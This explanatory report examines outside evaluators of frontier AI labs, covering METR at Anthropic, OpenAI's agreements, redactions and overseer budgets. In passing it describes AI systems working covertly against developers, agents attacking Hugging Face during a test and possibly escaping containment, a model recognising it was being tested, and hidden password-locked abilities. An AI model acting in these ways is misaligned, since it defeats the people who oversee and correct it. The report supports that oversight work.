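METR's embedded team at Anthropic has better terms. The company can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues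 who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, see less, do narrow investigations, and need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo, on November 16. According to the newsletter thezvi, Apollo will assess whether training gave models a reason to work covertly against their developer, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI supplies the computing and tools for these tests, so Apollo's main cost is labour, about $620,000 for six people over four months at $150 an hour.

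METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints and records of the model's attempts. It can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce, which studies AI systems and how people test them, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two hope to follow this with about eight weeks of deeper work in early 2027. Goodfire will study the model's internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi points out, this makes Goodfire closer to a contractor than an auditor, although it also plans to publish some findings.

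### What METR could learn at Anthropic

METR's study of research speed, which is separate from its embedded team's work, is the most detailed example of what borrowed access can provide. METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If it was, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than overseers expected. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

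The estimate starts from scores on many benchmarks, which Anthropic combines into one index adapted from Epoch AI's. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

For this comparison, METR needed scores that outsiders couldn't see. Its data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public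 models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but that the internal models make that reading hard to defend.

METR also had to find out why progress had sped up. A developer can speed up progress by increasing its training compute faster, without any help from AI. Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its compute, so outsiders can't rule this out. METR saw the training figures and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause.

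Staff interviews and surveys gave weaker evidence about AI's contribution. In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive on average with Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

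METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. METR thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

The result depends heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might arise because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but it wasn't confident because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

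About 2.5 people worked on METR's study for 11 weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, worth $165,000 at $150 an hour. METR also used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Training three models like the hypothetical $54 million one would cost $162 million, about a thousand times as much as METR's labour, and still wouldn't show how fast Anthropic's models were improving. For a question like this, matching the developer's resources is a poor substitute for access to its records.

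### What the public couldn't check

The study's terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't rework the analysis, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

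Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but they would lead Anthropic to remove much the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. A public institute with the same access could check METR's interpretation and announce whether it agreed, without publishing the redacted material.

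Evaluators can sometimes correct what a developer tells the public even when they can't publish the evidence. According to the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI was speeding up the company's work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But according to the private version, it was also plausible that the company had passed 2 overall, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

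METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Comparing the two versions took very little computing.

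### Can six people audit a laboratory?

The security specialist Jacob Krell doesn't think overseers can use the developer's resources instead of matching them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's embedded team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and will leave important things unreviewed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell replies that those examiners have whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each member of METR's team.

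The volume of AI output makes this harder. Reading everything the agent wrote in the earlier billion-token example would take all six people about six weeks, so they would have to use AI models to search the records. If the developer supplies the free tokens, these will probably be its own models, which are the least suitable for checking copies of themselves.

Krell also dismisses partial reviews as "sampling error dressed up as assurance", which is too harsh if the evaluators can draw a random sample from all the records. If they check 300 and find no problem, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the records contain a problem they would recognise, however many records there are. At an hour per record, six people would need little more than a week. But this only works if the evaluators choose the sample themselves, and it is a poor way to find a single serious incident among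 millions of harmless records.

A small team can therefore answer a well-chosen question, even if it can't certify a whole company, so it matters a great deal who chooses the question. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's November agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety policies, and METR had asked to examine internal incidents. The evaluators also can't use the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

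Thezvi argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint and argued that the structure makes it easy to hide things. The researchers are not neutral, but the limits they object to are in the terms OpenAI announced. Thezvi still welcomes the agreements as a possible first step, and they offer more than a few days with a finished model.

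Evaluators may also be lenient with a developer whose cooperation they need for their next project. METR's record is mildly reassuring. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access in August, though other developers might react differently to criticism.

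Direct payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic will fund evaluation work by Accenture, a consultancy it already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

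With public funding, the developer wouldn't need to pay evaluators, and the sums are modest because most of the cost is salaries. But a developer could still refuse to let evaluators in or keep its most revealing records from them. Leading developers committed to outside auditors in a White House accord they signed in September, but the accord is voluntary.

### Access as a duty

The European Union has gone further than the United States in specifying developers' duties in writing. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes how signatories can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

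The code requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example. That is four weeks, while METR takes one to two weeks to test a new model on its existing tasks. Four weeks is still too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, which ran from June to August.

The code's terms on access and computing would remove several of the obstacles described so far. Where appropriate, teams should be able to study the model's internal activity and test a version with the fewest safeguards, which would avoid the problem of refusals. They must have enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and should have engineers to help find faults in the tests. The code sets no minimum number of tokens or chip-hours, so a developer and an evaluator can still disagree about what is adequate.

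Developers normally also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. METR's trouble hiring suggests that experienced evaluators are scarce, so the second exception may matter. After release, developers must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model for further study.

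The code is voluntary, but the AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to evaluate models, either to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents don't settle it. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, appoint independent experts to do the work, and fine a developer that refuses. A developer therefore can't lawfully refuse these experts, although it can refuse METR.

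A legal right of access works best when the overseer knows what to ask for. METR revised its view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic several times during 11 weeks of cooperation, and a regulator that had to request each document formally would probably learn more slowly. Embedded evaluators can identify which records are informative, and regulators can then demand the same kinds of records from less cooperative developers.

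## What would a thorough overseer spend in a year, and does it need parity?

An overseer with a legal right to examine models still needs staff and money for tests. Today's overseers are small compared with the developers. Whether they are too small depends on how often and how thoroughly they have to test, and how much of the work they have to do themselves.

### What today's overseers have

The UK's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million (about $89 million) per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees in total, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for the institute. If spread evenly over three years, that would raise its budget to £106 million a year.

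Its American counterpart is much smaller. Congress gave NIST, the US standards agency, $55 million for AI work in the 2026 financial year, including $10 million reserved for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A loan from a government technology fund added about $5 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked for $28 million for 2027. But in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, still put the allocation at $10 million a year. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

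The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen gave those figures in a parliamentary reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. The office was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies as its enforcement powers took effect in August, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Transformer put the office's funding at €46.5 million in 2025.

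METR had 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express, and about 35 later, according to Business Standard. Philanthropy provides most of its funding. If we guess that each employee costs $500,000 a year, the $71 million that donors have recently committed would support 35 people for about four years.

Only part of this money pays for testing. AISI also advises ministers, researches safeguards and gives grants. One grant programme, the Alignment Project, totals £27 million, including money from partners, according to AISI's news page. About 100 of the EU AI Office's staff work outside the safety unit.

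The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that the US centre would cost $84 million a year if it did everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Staff who run evaluations and track AI progress would cost $13.7 million, or 16% of the total. Staff who build evaluations and write standards would cost $24.6 million. The rest would go on recruiting experts, working with industry and other governments, management, overheads, contractors and computing. A minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million.

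### A formula for the yearly bill

An overseer can estimate its spending with

annual cost = (models × test points per model × cost per round) + elicitation + interpretability + task building + staff.

A test point is one version of a model, finished or still in training, on which the overseer runs its tests. A round is one full set of those tests. The quantities in the bracket multiply, so an overseer that covers twice as many models, tests each one twice as often and doubles the cost of a round spends eight times as much on rounds. Task building stays outside the bracket because the same tasks can serve many rounds. Fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities can stay outside too if the overseer does it once per model. But if training continues, that fine-tuning soon goes out of date, and the overseer has to pay for it again at later test points.

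EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models so that others could study how a language model changes during training. There are 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 versions that researchers could test. Perlitz and colleagues, quoted in the Hugging Face article, warn that evaluation costs "may even surpass those of pretraining" when researchers test the checkpoints.

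Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the warning is easy to check. If each round used 600 million tokens, a typical amount for HELM, 154 rounds would use 92 billion. By the T ÷ 3D formula, that is 10% of the compute used to train one of the models. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, so at the rates assumed earlier the share of the training cost in dollars is about 50%. A set of tests twice as long would cost slightly more than the pretraining did. The share is this high more because Pythia's training was short than because its models are small. The article concludes that evaluation dominates the cost for small models, but the number of parameters cancels out of the formula. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the same 154 rounds would use 0.15% of the training compute.

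Long agent tests change the result for frontier models too. The 500-run test described earlier uses up to 500 billion tokens. At that maximum, 120 rounds would take as much compute as the whole 20-trillion-token training run. An overseer that could easily afford one round still couldn't afford to repeat it at every checkpoint.

### Why test before training ends?

Overseers could avoid this multiplication by waiting for the finished model, as most outside testers do now. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks that is too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. He argues that a clever model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which makes his argument hard to dismiss, although it doesn't prove that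 the agents had the kind of lasting bad aims he has in mind.

The same attack is also a reason for caution about testing more often, because every test of a capable hacking agent gives it another chance to escape. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but that none of them solves the problem of containing something much cleverer than its keepers. An overseer that tests at more points therefore also has to spend more on containment.

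The overseer needs far fewer than 154 tests. If it tests each time the compute spent on a run doubles, ten tests cover the run from 0.2% of its total compute to the end. But half the run then falls between the last two tests. Late reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour quickly, so some of the ten tests probably belong there instead. If the developer waited two weeks for each result, ten tests would also add 20 weeks to the training.

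### Three yearly budgets

The three scenarios below assume that developers release a total of 20 major models a year, each like the hypothetical model that cost $54 million to pretrain. They also assume that each employee costs $350,000 a year, the Institute for Progress's figure for a technical post including overheads.

**Release testing.** The overseer runs one round of standard agent tests, including repeats, on each finished model. Each round costs $236,500, the earlier high estimate. The overseer uses public tests, does no fine-tuning and employs 15 people.

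**Deep testing.** The overseer tests each model twice, before and after the developer adds its final safeguards. Each test consists of 500 runs of a billion tokens each, with most of the input stored, and costs $500,000. For each model, the overseer also pays for ten rounds of reinforcement learning with the shorter attempts ($1.8 million), and for a probe, a Jacobian lens and four modest dictionaries ($12,000). Each year it builds 100 week-long tasks at $36,000 each and runs one laboratory trial with 635 participants, which costs $3.8 million if laboratory space and supplies cost as much as wages. The overseer has 100 staff.

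**Testing throughout training.** The overseer does all of this and also tests each of the year's five most important models at ten points during training, with one round of reinforcement learning at each point. It trains dictionaries for every layer and a cross-layer transcoder for each of these models ($5.4 million per model). It builds twice as many tasks, runs two laboratory trials and employs 300 people. Finally, it repeats each of the five training runs twice. One repeat leaves out whatever the overseer suspects of causing a dangerous behaviour, and the other changes only the random starting values, to show how much the behaviour varies by chance.

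| Yearly cost | Release testing | Deep testing | Throughout training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test rounds | $4.7 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| Elicitation by fine-tuning | none | $36 million | $45 million |
| Interpretability | none | $0.2 million | $27 million |
| Tasks and laboratory trials | none | $7.4 million | $14.8 million |
| Repeated training runs | none | none | $540 million |
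| Staff | $5.3 million | $35 million | $105 million |
| Total | $10 million | $99 million | $777 million |
| Average cost per model ÷ one $54 million training run | 0.9% | 9% | 72% |
| Total ÷ OpenAI's development compute in 2024 | 0.2% | 2% | 16% |

The last row compares an overseer of the whole industry with a single developer. If five developers each spent $5 billion a year, even testing throughout training, at $777 million, would cost only 3% of their combined development compute. OpenAI's 2024 figure is also old. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in half of 2026, and $777 million is less than 7% of that amount doubled to cover a full year.

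These totals are close to real budgets. Release testing costs about what the US centre receives, and deep testing costs slightly more than AISI's £66 million, though AISI has other things to pay for. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to its centre as Britain does to AISI. That would cover the most expensive scenario.

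The estimates differ more on what the money buys. The Institute for Progress sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million estimate. That would pay for release testing of all 20 models, but deep testing needs about $56 million for test rounds, fine-tuning and interpretability. The institute's figure for computing looks too low, unless developers provide a lot of computing for free, even though the institute is arguing for a larger budget and might be expected to estimate too high.

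Developers may well give an overseer free use of their models. HM Treasury reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits, three times AISI's yearly budget, to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. With the same kind of help, including fine-tuning on the developers' chips, deep testing would cost an overseer about $43 million. AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares the programme with other researchers, and the programme is of limited use for studying closed models whose parameters stay in the developer's data centre.

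The totals depend most on two assumptions, one about the reuse of stored text and the other about the price of the repeated training runs. If the provider reused no stored text, each long round would cost $2.25 million, and deep testing would cost $169 million. The price of the repeated runs matters much more, because they make up 69% of the most expensive scenario, which would cost $237 million without them. If each of the five original runs had cost $500 million instead of $54 million, the ten repeats alone would cost $5 billion, as much as all of OpenAI's development compute in 2024.

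### The argument for parity

Someone might accept all these sums and still say that the overseer hasn't looked hard enough. The argument for resource parity has three premises:

1. A sound test must find the most that a model can do.
2. Only an effort on the developer's scale will find it.
3. The overseer has to make that effort itself.

If all three are true, an overseer needs a budget close to the developer's. Each is true in some cases, but an overseer needs parity only when all three are true at once.

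### Must a test find the most a model can do?

An overseer doesn't need parity for the many decisions that depend on whether a model has passed a threshold. Suppose a rule requires strong protections for any model that can break into a hospital's network. A single break-in shows that the rule applies, once reviewers have ruled out cheating, and nobody has to find out what else the model could have done. The Institute for Progress describes Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help. For models like these, an overseer would learn more from testing the protections than from measuring the exact upper limit of their hacking ability.

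It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability. If an agent fails in n independent runs, then at 95% confidence its true success rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n.

To rule out a 1% success rate, the overseer needs about 300 runs that all fail. At $1,000 per billion-token run, that costs $300,000. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time takes 100 runs on average to produce its first success. So for a single method of testing, ruling out that rate costs only about three times as much as finding a first success.

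Most of the extra cost comes from having to try other methods, because a failed run is evidence only against the method the testers used. If they tried 20 combinations of prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning 300 times each, the runs would cost $6 million. Testing more combinations would give them more confidence, but one they hadn't tried might still work.

The same is true of tests of safeguards: the alarming result is cheap to establish and the reassuring one is expensive.

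A regulator can save a lot of money by requiring protections unless the developer makes a convincing case that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The regulator would then look for a single counterexample, which is much easier than proving the developer's case. The drawback is that some harmless models would carry protections they didn't need. That seems acceptable for closed models. The decision is harder for open-weight models because anyone can remove the protections, so the regulator may have to either allow the release or forbid it. For those models, requiring evaluators to find the most a model can do is close to right.

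### Does finding it take developer-scale effort?

An overseer usually doesn't need parity if the ability is already in the model. In experiments on password-locked models, a single good example often restored most of a hidden ability, and the training cost was trivial. The need for parity is more plausible for abilities that somebody might add later, since a determined developer can keep training for months. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b found only small gains in hacking, but it can't show what a much larger effort would have achieved.

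Overseers can also extrapolate from cheaper runs, either by extending the curve of success against token budget or by dividing a long task into stages, as AISI did with The Last Ones. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of getting through each of four stages. It will complete the whole task once in 625 runs on average, so at $1,000 a run, testers would spend an average of $625,000 to see one success. If they instead start 50 runs at the beginning of each stage, the 200 shorter runs cost about $50,000. Multiplying the four success rates then estimates the overall rate, usually to within a factor of about three.

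This works only if the testers can start the agent in a realistic position at each stage. An agent that has reached the third stage by itself may have left a trail that gets it caught, or may have found a password that makes the fourth stage easy. It may also find a route that skips the stages. The estimate can show that an ability is probably close, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the ability is absent.

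Smaller training runs can also sometimes stand in for full-size ones. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, takes 1% of the compute, so ten repeats would cost $5.4 million instead of $540 million. If the dangerous behaviour appears in the small models and disappears when the overseer removes the suspected cause, that is useful evidence about the large one. The experiment provides almost no evidence if the behaviour never appears in the small models.

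Many cheap experiments can add up to a large bill. Final training runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's development compute in 2024, and much of the rest presumably went on experiments that were each far smaller than a final run. An overseer that tried to answer every research question with small experiments could end up spending as much as a developer without ever training a large model.

More computing may not help at all with a model that recognises tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Apollo examined it.

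### Must the overseer make the effort itself?

This is the weakest of the three premises. A developer that finds a dangerous ability can hand over the transcript, and the overseer can replay the run for the price of a single attempt. The overseer has to be more sceptical when the developer reports that it tried hard and found nothing.

It can check how hard the developer tried without repeating all of the work. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some of them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and the same method works for weaknesses in a model. Suppose a developer knows of 40 ways to get around its safeguards. The overseer's smaller team, working without seeing that list, finds ten, and eight of them are on it. The developer has then probably found about 80% of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of

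40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

With only ten findings, the estimate is rough, and the developer's true share could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The estimate is also probably too high, because two teams looking for the same weaknesses will both tend to find the easy ones. But if only two of the overseer's ten findings were on the developer's list, there would be strong reason to doubt the developer's claim to have tested thoroughly, and the overseer would have learned this from a much smaller search than the developer's.

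This kind of checking takes people, and there may well be too few of them now. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that overseeing the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people in Brussels, compared with roughly 35 now. Transformer quotes Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, calling for at least 200 in the AI Office's safety and compliance units. Even 200 is less than 4% of Anthropic's headcount, so people who think the office is badly understaffed are still asking for far less than parity.

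The better argument for doing the work independently is that the developer can refuse access. Chan told Axios that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. But matching the developer's computing power wouldn't remove that dependence. The EU's power to demand access, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, addresses the problem more directly, though Stan points out that the EU has given that power to a very small team.

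An overseer needs enough capacity to run some tests that the developer can't see or influence. If it depended entirely on the developer's credits and chips, the developer could see how the overseer tests and train the next model to pass. Deep testing with the overseer's own money would cost about 2% of what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024, so this much independence doesn't require parity.

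### Work that still costs as much as development

A few oversight tasks do approach the developer's costs, and some exceed the cost of the model itself:

| Task | Cost | Cost ÷ one $54 million training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large dictionaries at three points in every layer | $67 million | 1.2 |
| Long agent tests at 154 checkpoints | $77 million | 1.4 |
| Two full-size repeats of the training run | $108 million | 2 |
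| Ten attempts at reinforcement learning on very long tasks | $180 million | 3.3 |
| Enough billion-token runs to rule out a one-in-a-million success rate | $3 billion | 56 |

An overseer can usually run the agent tests at selected checkpoints instead of at every one. The large dictionaries are hard to justify until there is better evidence that they find dangers that cheaper methods miss. An overseer should not run an agent three million times to rule out a one-in-a-million success rate, because a second safeguard or a limit on what the agent can reach would reduce the same risk for much less money.

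Heavy reinforcement learning and full-size repeats are harder to replace. After a developer releases an open-weight model, a state or a rich company could train it further on long tasks at great expense, and a small test can't show what the resulting model could do. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models, small repeats can't reveal its cause.

Even for this work, an overseer would seldom need to own a developer's resources. The hypothetical training run takes 27 million chip-hours, so repeating it in 90 days would take about 12,500 chips. A government could rent them, but it would also need the developer's training data and software, and staff who knew how to use them. It would probably do better to make the developer repeat the run while the overseer chose what to change and watched the work.
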